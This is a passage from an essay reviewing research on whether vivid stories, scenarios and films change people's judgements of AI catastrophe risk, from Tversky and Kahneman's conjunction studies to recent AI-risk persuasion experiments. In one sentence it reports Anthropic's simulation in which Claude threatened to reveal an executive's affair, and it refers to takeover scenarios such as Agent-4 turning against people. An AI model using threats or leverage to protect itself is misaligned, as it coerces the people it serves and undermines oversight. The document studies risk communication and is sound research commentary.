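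In the scenario, AI automates programming about 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence after about 32. At 65% of that pace, automating programming would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), until late 2027, and reaching superintelligence about 49 months (32 ÷ 0.65), until spring 2029. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. It also recorded a miss on the scenario's prediction that China would start to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, because the team thought it would probably have heard by August if that had happened.

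The authors graded their own predictions. They averaged the scores for each category, which gave 65% in February, but averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75%. The successes mostly concern programming, revenue and computing power. They are no evidence about whether an AI like Agent-4 would turn against people, which is the part of the story that frightens readers.

The team's biggest error was predicting that the public would come to regard AI as a more important issue. The survey they used to check this showed no increase. They suspect that they chose a poor measure, because AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier. The result is still awkward for them, because they chose to tell a story partly to make the danger feel more pressing than an abstract argument could.

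## Whether vivid stories change judgements of probability

The survey that disappointed the *AI 2027* team couldn't isolate the effect of their story, because much else happened that year. Psychologists avoid this problem by describing the same event differently to two groups and comparing the probabilities they give. They did this with elections, illnesses and wars decades before anyone tried it with AI risk.

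### Adding an invasion of Poland

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. As Tversky and Kahneman report in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

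The longer story can't be more probable than the shorter one, but the forecasters rated it more than three times as probable. Students at the University of British Columbia made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. One group put the chance of such a flood anywhere in North America at 2.2%, while another put the chance of an earthquake in California causing one at 3.1%.

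The effect of added detail depends on whether it explains the event. In another experiment, students read about Mr P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. That rose to 50% when the option said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, even though adding a motive makes the claim narrower.

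The effect weakens when one detail no longer explains the other. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two men with no connection to each other, the error rate fell to 29%. A writer who wants readers to believe in a catastrophe would therefore do better to explain why it happens than to add details such as the colour of the drones.

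Tversky and Kahneman tried hard to rule out the possibility that people simply misread such questions. Their most famous question described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had marched against nuclear power and weapons. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Some might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, so the researchers changed it to a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, but 57% still got it wrong. Practising doctors did no better with symptoms. On average, 91% of them ranked a likely symptom together with an unlikely one as more probable than the unlikely one alone, though nearly all had understood the question.

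Asking the question differently helps. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when people think about how many cases out of, say, a hundred fit a description, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. This method works better for heart attacks than for extinction. A pollster could ask people to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and estimate how many end in an AI catastrophe, but nobody has observed such a world ending, so people would have no past cases to base their estimates on.

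A better objection to the Polish result is that the story may have corrected an error. The communist government in Warsaw had imposed martial law in December 1981, so an invasion was a serious possibility. Reading about one may have reminded forecasters of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group, which said 0.14%, had overlooked. No forecaster answered both questions, so nobody was individually inconsistent. The two groups' answers can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show whether the story raised the estimate too far or the bare description kept it too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but that hardly helps settle the question, because both answers were well below 1%.

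The same uncertainty affects any comparison between a sudden takeover and a less dramatic pathway. If people judge a takeover described in detail to be more probable than a decline described vaguely, they may be overrating the takeover, underrating the decline, or both.

### Imagining a winner

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a story. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did, although they had received no new information about either candidate. A second experiment, about a college football team's coming season, gave results in the same direction.

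Earlier researchers had asked people to explain a hypothetical event, which might have persuaded them by supplying causes. Carroll applied the availability heuristic to future events, arguing that an event could seem likelier just because it had become easier to picture, even without a causal explanation. The two accounts are hard to separate, though, because a student who pictures Carter winning may well think about why voters chose him.

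In later experiments, people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to think the event more likely to happen to them. Imagining can also change what people do. Homeowners in these experiments who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when a company offered it.

Each of Carroll's students imagined only one winner. *AI 2027* has two endings, and a reader who pictures both imagines survival as well as extinction. A reader who stops after the deadly ending pictures only one outcome, which is closer to what Carroll's students did.

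### What a vague description leaves out

Tversky returned to the subject with Derek Koehler in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when somebody considers it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the support:

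P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Someone could expand "death by accident" into "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or by any other accident", which covers exactly the same deaths. Psychologists call this unpacking. In the theory, the longer description has at least as much support as the short one, and usually more, because it may remind people of accidents they had forgotten and it draws attention to those they already had in mind.

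Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who were told about a young actress with pain in her lower abdomen. Half of the doctors divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average gave 50% to "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. These three and "none of the above" got 69% in total, although together they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one. Any doctor could have thought of appendicitis without help, but the doctors evidently gave it less weight when the list didn't name it.

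The researchers then described a 67-year-old farmer with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%, even though only one of the outcomes could happen. The physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about. Medical students judged only whether such a patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, which left no other possibility unspecified, and their two averages added up to 99%.

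Support theory therefore suggests that people may underrate an undramatic pathway. Writers usually describe a takeover in parts, such as a theft, a secret plan and a virus. The alternative may appear in a survey as "some other way" or "loss of human influence", so the reader has to supply the parts. Tversky and Kahneman similarly warned in 1983 that judging probabilities from scenarios favours an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan that fails. Slow decline is closer to the second kind because it could start in any of many institutions.

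Some invented numbers show how much the wording could matter. Suppose a person's support is 2 for a sudden takeover, 1 for "catastrophe by some slower route" and 17 for "no catastrophe". Suppose the question then names three slower routes instead, in the economy, culture and government, and each gets a support of 1. Finally, suppose the question also lists several ways things could go well, and this doubles the support for survival to 34.

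| What the person reads | Sudden takeover | Undramatic catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the takeover in detail | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| The undramatic routes listed too | 9% | 14% | 77% |
| The ways to survive listed too | 5% | 8% | 87% |

Listing the undramatic routes makes them look more probable than a takeover and raises the total chance of catastrophe from 15% to 23%. Listing the ways to survive then lowers it to 13%, below where it started. The rows all describe the same world, in different detail. Support theory therefore implies that a fair comparison should describe every outcome, including the one in which nothing terrible happens, in about the same detail. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advised doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity. The theory doesn't imply that the public underrates AI catastrophe as a whole.

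Listing possibilities can also change a decision. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a head scan. One version mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause. The other added four causes, some of them dangerous, that a doctor might have thought of anyway. The share who said they would order the scan was 20% with the first version and 32% with the second. The same effect may influence governments deciding which AI risks to prepare for, though a policy usually involves more people than a request for a scan.

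### Lists that backfire

Unpacking doesn't always raise the estimate. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming typical examples had no effect, and that naming untypical ones lowered the judged probability. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". Sloman and colleagues suggest that readers of the longer version think about cirrhosis instead of cancer and heart disease.

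The variety of examples in a description also affects how probable people think it is. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 people. In one question, some people judged the chance that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", while others read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Across all the questions, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were varied. In a pilot study with 86 Italians, the answers to descriptions without examples fell in between. Three cities in the same region may have led people to think of only part of Europe.

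In six studies, Redden and Frederick (*Unpacking Unpacking*, 2011) found that describing an event in more detail often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They attribute this to the effort of reading a longer, more complex description, which people seem to take as a sign that the event is improbable.

These results complicate the case for spelling out undramatic pathways. A writer who lists a tax office, a benefits office and a customs office might leave readers thinking only about bureaucracy. An obscure example, such as automated voting by pension funds, might take the place of a more alarming one, such as most people losing their jobs. A list that ranges across work, war and religion should do better. But Redden and Frederick's finding suggests that a three-page list may seem far-fetched to readers.

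The original theory is therefore too simple to be a general rule. It seems most likely to hold for possibilities that people would otherwise overlook, and gradual disempowerment is probably still one of these for most people.

### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

Businesses have long paid consultants to write scenarios, on the theory that imagining several futures corrects overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the method on political experts, some of whom judged whether Canada would break up, around the time of Quebec's independence referendum. When he asked for the probabilities of a few broad outcomes, their answers added up to 100%, as they should. He then divided each outcome into more specific stories. As Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, these combined factors such as separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns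 and the level of acrimony. The experts' probabilities now added up to 158% on average.

Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes are normally the better forecasters, but they did worst in this exercise, with probabilities that added up to 209%. According to Econlib (2006), an economics site, foxes who specialised in the country in question were the most susceptible. The hedgehogs did better here because they refused to take odd possibilities seriously.

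Dividing every number by the total brings the sum back to 100%, but it didn't restore the foxes' accuracy. Their corrected forecasts were less accurate than those they made before the exercise, and no better than the hedgehogs'. If the stories had inflated every outcome by the same proportion, the division would have returned the original forecasts. An outcome that had gone from 20% to about 32%, for example, would have returned to 20% (32 ÷ 1.58). The exercise must therefore have inflated some outcomes more than others. According to Econlib, the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

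Tetlock's exercise is the most worrying evidence here for anyone who writes AI scenarios, because the people it misled were informed, open-minded and used to forecasting, and they did much the same thing as Kokotajlo's team did for *AI 2027*. But the evidence is limited because Canada stayed together and the old order mostly survived in the cases Tetlock chose, so anything that made change seem more likely was bound to reduce accuracy. If Quebec had voted to leave, as it came within about one percentage point of doing in 1995, imagining scenarios might have seemed to improve the foxes' forecasts.

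Training may prevent some of the damage. In a later forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run, the organisers gave some forecasters lessons that taught them to build scenarios and warned them against incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that something is feasible, but that using them as the main way to estimate probabilities could be "highly misleading".

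### The elusive effect of vividness

Research suggests that stories are powerful, but the evidence that vividness persuades people is much weaker. In the 1970s many psychologists took it for granted that concrete, colourful information is more persuasive than dull, abstract information. In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* and found that most had failed to show this. Colourful wording, photographs and video usually made no reliable difference to what people concluded. The main exception was the case history, an account of one particular person, which often had more influence than statistics.

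In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) tried to explain why vividness so often had no effect on people's judgements. They proposed that vivid material makes people think more about a subject and recall more of what they already know about it. Whether this makes the message more persuasive depends on what they recall. A vivid advertisement for a restaurant might remind one person of a good meal and another of food poisoning, and the two effects cancel out across an audience. A picture of a red-eyed robot could likewise remind one reader of Hinton's warnings about AI and another of *The Terminator*.

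More than thirty years after Taylor and Thompson called the effect of vividness "elusive", Blondé and Girandola (2016) used the word again in the title of a meta-analysis, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, which pooled the results of many studies. Research on narratives has found a more consistent effect. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard, also in 2016, pooled experiments on narrative persuasion and found that reading or watching a story moved people's beliefs towards the view it expressed. The effect was real but small. The average correlation was about 0.17, and squaring it shows that the story accounted for about 3% of the variation in beliefs.

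The dispute arises partly because people use "vivid" to mean several things. Most of the experiments that Taylor and Thompson reviewed kept the argument the same and changed how it looked or sounded. Tversky and Kahneman added a cause, Carroll asked people to simulate an outcome, and support theory concerns possibilities that people forget. Any of these can raise a probability estimate without colourful prose. If Scott Alexander's rewriting had only made *AI 2027* more fun to read, the vividness studies suggest that it would have changed people's estimates little, though many more people might still have finished it. The scenario's sequence of events, in which each step seems to lead to the next, is more likely to change minds.

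Much of the vividness research concerned attitudes rather than judgements of probability. A shopper can come to like a product more without changing their estimate of the chance that it will break. This research therefore weakens the claim that vivid stories make people believe in AI doom, but doesn't refute it.

### Building a future out of memories

*Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2024) studies what people use to judge a new risk when they have no earlier cases to count. The economists surveyed 4,525 Americans in three rounds during 2020, before COVID vaccines were available, and asked how many of every 1,000 people who caught the disease would die. The average answer was 86 and the median was 33, while scientists estimated about 7.

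The differences between people were stranger than the overall pessimism. Those who had been in hospital in the past year for something other than COVID put the death rate at 11.8%, against 7.9% for everybody else, though a person's own hospital stay is almost no evidence of how deadly a new virus is for other people. Respondents whose estimates of how many Americans have red hair were in the top third put the death rate at 12.2% on average, against 7.0% for those in the bottom third. Old people were much less worried about themselves than young people, though they were in far more danger. People over 68 put their own chance of dying at 3.6% on average when it was 4.7%, and people under 31 put theirs at 8% when it was about 0.01%.

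Bordalo and colleagues explain these patterns with a model of memory. When people think about a risk, they recall past experiences and use them to imagine it. The more similar an experience is to the risk, the more it helps, so a hospital stay makes it easier to picture dying of COVID. But recalling an experience unlike the risk can keep people from recalling one that would have helped. Old people have lived through many troubles other than epidemics, which may be why they found it harder to imagine dying in one.

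Survey answers alone can't prove this, since people who have been in hospital may differ from others in other ways. So the team also ran an experiment on the risk of a severe cyberattack, prompting randomly chosen participants to recall particular experiences. Recalling an experience raised their estimates of the risk more if it resembled a cyberattack, even when it came from an unrelated part of life. Recalling one experience also reduced the influence of other memories.

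The researchers mention the arrival of AI as another new shock of this type. Their model concerns things people have lived through, and a film is at best secondhand experience, but if films work in a similar way, they give people plenty of material for imagining a sudden takeover. The model's prediction for gradual disempowerment is less obvious. Nearly everyone has argued with an automated phone line or watched a computer take over part of a job, so people can easily imagine the first stages of the tax office's decline. But like the old people in the COVID survey, they also remember troubles they survived, and this could make the early stages seem familiar and the ending seem impossible.

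### Stories that people know to be irrelevant

Readers of fiction know that the events never happened, and readers of the Sable story and *Europe 2031* were told not to take them as predictions. Recent experiments suggest that such a label removes much, but not all, of a story's influence.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, told 1,500 people about four invented companies. Analysts had rated each company, and participants earned money for guessing what percentage of the ratings were positive. They knew every percentage was equally likely, so the sensible guess without more information was 50. For each company, they then saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad. For two companies the verdict came alone, and for the other two it came with a short story that pointed in the same direction. After an initial guess, participants learned whether the verdict concerned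 that company. If it concerned a different one, the verdict and any story with it were uninformative, so their guess should have gone back to 50.

Participants' final guesses were off by only about 1 percentage point in the direction of the verdict after a worthless verdict alone, but by 4.2 points after a worthless story. Half the participants saw videos instead of text, and the error after a worthless story was somewhat larger with video (5.2 points against 3.3). But worthless verdicts also had a larger effect on video, and the amount the stories added to that effect did not differ significantly between video and text. This fits the older finding that the medium matters less than people expect.

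The extra effect remained when the correction appeared on the same screen as the question, and when people had to confirm that they had read it. It remained even when they knew from the start that the story was irrelevant, which is close to the position of someone opening a novel. About a third of the average effect appeared among people who said the story hadn't influenced them. Participants were also more confident after a worthless story than after a worthless verdict, although their guesses were further from the right answer.

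But replacing the stories with neutral ones eliminated the extra effect. Adding detail wasn't enough; the story had to make the company look good or bad. Musolff and colleagues think that a story prompts a mental simulation, which brings similar companies to mind and shifts the starting point from which people judge. They also asked people to describe the company aloud and used a program to analyse their tone of voice, but not their words. Whether a discredited story had been favourable or unfavourable showed in people's tone about twice as strongly as it did for a discredited verdict.

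We can't assume that the 4.2-point shift would carry over to estimates of extinction risk. A shift from 50% to about 54% is small, but a shift from 1% to 5% would multiply the estimate by five, and the experiment doesn't show that a story could do that. Participants also knew only what the researchers told them about these companies, and people who already have an opinion about AI may be harder to persuade. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a disclaimer on the first page cancels the effect of what follows.

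To test how long such effects last, Thomas Graeber and two of the same researchers, Roth and Zimmermann, gave people either a story or a statistic and measured their beliefs immediately and again a day later (*Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, 2024). The story's effect had faded considerably after just one day, by 32%, but the statistic's had faded by 73%. People had mostly forgotten the number but could still recall what happened in the story.

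### What disaster films do to an audience

A film is longer and more gripping than anything in these experiments, and far more people see it. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear war and its effects on Kansas and Missouri. Around 100 million people watched. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze hoped the film would turn the public against the arms race, and supporters of President Reagan's defence policy feared it would.

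William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans immediately before and after the broadcast and found that opinions had hardly changed. Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for nearly four decades and already knew that a war would be horrible. The film gave them little reason to change their minds about how likely one was or which policy would prevent it.

Reagan had seen the film at Camp David the month before. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The film upset him, but the conclusion he drew was one he already believed. The political scientist Beth Fischer has argued that it was nevertheless one of several things that pushed him towards negotiating with Moscow. If so, the film could have mattered through its effect on Reagan,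 even though it barely changed poll results. That is very hard to prove from one diary, since he also had other reasons to negotiate.

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) gave researchers a better opportunity, because they could ask about specific effects of climate change. In the film, warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans around its release and found that people who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't, and thought several of its possible effects more likely. But viewers had chosen to see the film, and people already worried about the climate may have been more likely to go. Leiserowitz tried to allow for such differences, but a survey can't remove them all. Most Americans never saw the film in a cinema, and opinion in the country as a whole barely changed.

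For *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British viewers before and after the film. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many said they were strongly motivated to act. But they thought it less likely that climate change would cause extreme events. They had trouble telling the science from the drama, and some may have dismissed the real possibility along with the film's absurd version of it.

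Worry therefore rose after the film, while perceived probability fell. The film would have looked like a success or a failure for climate campaigners depending on which of the two a poll measured. The fall in perceived probability counts against the simplest version of Bostrom's argument, in which audiences come to believe whatever makes a good story. It fits much better with his and Yudkowsky's other fear, that people who associate a danger with an implausible film will find the danger implausible.

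The British study measured how viewers had changed soon after they left the cinema. They were motivated to act on climate change but told the researchers they didn't know what they could do. Such concern may fade quickly, but one viewing of one film can't show what happens to people who have watched similar stories since childhood.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied longer exposure to films in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment about fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons, and the link was stronger among the politically active. Reminding people of these films during the survey had much less effect. The first result is a correlation, so it may only mean that people who dislike armed robots enjoy films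 in which the robots lose. The weak effect of the reminder suggests that films shape opinion over years, if at all, and that a campaigner gains little by mentioning *The Terminator* in a speech.

Young and Carpenter measured opposition to autonomous weapons. A person can want to ban these weapons because a machine shouldn't decide who dies, or because one might shoot the wrong people, and still think it very unlikely that AI will ever take over.

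## What experiments with AI risk stories have found

Researchers have tested articles, arguments and stories about AI risk on several thousand people, but they rarely measured the same thing. Some asked participants how likely they thought a catastrophe was, while others asked about concern, trust or support for regulation.

### What a frightening article changes

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups for her dissertation. Three groups each read an article about how AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. One article covered only the dangers, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group, the control, read none of these.

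The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a 7-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was about a third of the control group's. Estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe within five or ten years showed the same pattern, so fear and estimated probability rose together, unlike among the British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow*. But readers also found the frightening article less credible, which limited its effect.

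Support for a federal agency to regulate AI was higher among readers of each of the three articles than in the control group. It was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the three groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's result partly to its readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. The frightening article raised support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development the most.

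The articles differed in content as well as tone. Readers who learn that promising safety work is under way have a reason to lower their estimate of the danger, however they feel about it, so the study can't show that fear itself changed the estimates. Johanna also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Her study is still the clearest evidence that a short text can raise the probability people give to an AI catastrophe, because the control group rules out the possibility that opinion was changing anyway.

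Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller, indirect test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They asked whether readers' opinions change when a writer describes software as if it thinks and decides. They gave 718 Americans without a computer science background neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, written in humanlike or plainer language. The wording made little or no difference, which fits the older research on vividness.

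To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a report on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. After reading it, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The averages fell by 0.40 and 0.32 points, or 10% and 8% of the scale's range. On the whole, their views about AI replacing workers didn't change.

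The packet seemed not to make people more afraid of losing control of AI. Average agreement with statements about this danger even fell slightly, which is odd after three texts about it. The questions are the likely reason. Before reading, people judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, including that humans might be unable to turn off an advanced AI. Readers of the neutral articles answered the same questions, so they provide a comparison, though Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group:

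| Change in average answer, in points | Doomsday packet | Neutral articles on language models | Neutral articles on recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is better) | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Faith in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.72 |

Agreement about losing control fell least among the Doomsday readers, so the packet may well have made them more worried than they would otherwise have been. But the gap between them and the language-model readers is only 0.21 points and could be chance. Hou and colleagues didn't ask anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

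### One victim, or yourself

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward, Noetel and colleagues tested whether the advantage of case histories over statistics extends to AI risks. They showed 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a harm such as facial recognition bias, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Some read about a single victim, and others read statistics about the same problem.

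Concern rose after both kinds of story and was 0.06 points higher after those with a single victim. That difference is statistically significant but small. Based on the sample size and p-value, it is at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

The published account contradicts itself about the reason. The text describes the single-victim stories as more vivid, while the caption of a figure describes them as less vivid. The reported numbers support the text. Ward and colleagues coded single-victim stories as 1 and statistical ones as 2, and calculated how much of the difference in concern ran through vividness:

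(effect of statistics on vividness) × (effect of vividness on concern) = −0.04

If vividness makes people more concerned, the second term is positive, so the first must be negative, meaning the statistical stories were less vivid. The caption is almost certainly a mistake, because it could be right only if vividness made people less concerned, and the study concludes the opposite.

Vividness therefore accounts for about two thirds of the difference (0.04 out of 0.06). But Ward and colleagues didn't assign vividness at random, so something that goes with it, such as sympathy for the victim, could be the real cause.

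The story that people found most compelling was an invented one about a single victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The other stories all came from news reports. This is slight evidence that a story needn't be true to worry people, though this one was about a poisoning rather than extinction. Ward and colleagues still advise people who warn about existential risk to be vivid. They would replace a well-known example, in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, with one in which AI systems earn money and rent hardware until there are billions of them. The second is easier to picture, but neither example has a victim, and the experiment didn't test either of them.

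A writer can also put the reader in the story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that asks people about their circumstances and uses AI to help them write about their own lives after some event. It supplies an opening and, whenever they pause, suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. The stories were about subjects other than AI risk. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites.

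Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written text on the same topic, and the other used the program to write about something irrelevant, either meeting a celebrity or a world in which sounds turn into colours. These are the program's effects, in standard deviations:

| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the expert's text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
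| Felt closeness, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert's text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average co-writer felt closer to the issue than about 64% of the people who read the expert's text. Feeling close meant being able to imagine the effects on one's own life and finding the issue relevant. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't ask how likely the event was.

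Closeness rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes toward satellites changed much more than attitudes toward science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years. They didn't test this directly. If they are right, the science funding experiment may be the better guide to attitudes toward AI, which people have also heard a lot about.

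About a third of the comments on what had worked in the satellite stories were about discovering how much of everyday life, including card payments, depends on satellites. Support theory would predict such discoveries, since the stories described consequences that the phrase "satellite cybersecurity" leaves out. Being absorbed in a story seems to have mattered less than finding it relevant, although the evidence for this is correlational.

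Specific details helped some people and put others off. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the science story working and for it failing. Some thought nobody would wait that long for cancer treatment, and others doubted that funding cuts would be the cause. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, but attitudes also moved more there, so some readers' doubts about a detail don't necessarily cancel out a story's effect on everyone else.

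### Arguments against stories

In four informal polls of about 570 Americans, AI Impacts tested arguments that contained no story. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven written arguments and estimated the chance again. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

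In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Estimates averaged 24%, and the real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. People rated the argument about music the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. A campaigner who asks an audience whether an argument is convincing may therefore learn little about whether it changes their minds.

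In an earlier round, which printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. People also gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider. The average shift was only 1.3 points, so the design of the form may have affected the answers more than the arguments did.

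Johanna's articles had a clearer effect than AI Impacts' arguments, but this does not show that stories work better than arguments. Her articles were not stories in the way *AI 2027* is, and the two studies used different questions and designs. For a fair comparison, researchers have to randomly assign people from the same population to read either a story or an argument.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest, though it studied AI experts instead of the public. Field surveyed 111 experts, mostly academic researchers, and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. One was an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for worrying about AI's goals, and another was an older essay in which Bill Joy warns mainly about other technologies. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, was what Field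 calls a vivid and emotionally resonant scenario of the near future. The fourth, from the magazine WIRED, was about AI misuse and did not mention extinction.

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Concern rose slightly, but neither that change nor the differences between the readings were statistically significant. The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One participant dismissed the text they had read as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

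This doesn't show that stories and arguments work equally well. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. The gap in closeness between the As-If Machine and the expert's text was less than half that. The readings also differed in subject and in how famous their authors were. Field measured opinions only right after the reading, so the survey couldn't detect a delayed advantage like the one stories had a day later in the memory experiments.

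### Newcomers and experts

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the case that AI poses an extinction risk in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then challenged him with questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Of about 180 people present, 89 filled in matching surveys before and after the event.

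The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, so the median answer moved up by only one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates.

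The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. People may also feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just heard, and Soares was one of the study's two authors, though the survey was anonymous. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, which tested news articles and videos on Americans and Dutch people, used the same before-and-after design, which can't separate the effect of a message from the effect of participants guessing what the researchers hope to hear.

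People who knew less about the subject tended to raise their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to say much about experts, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, and the groups started with similar estimates.

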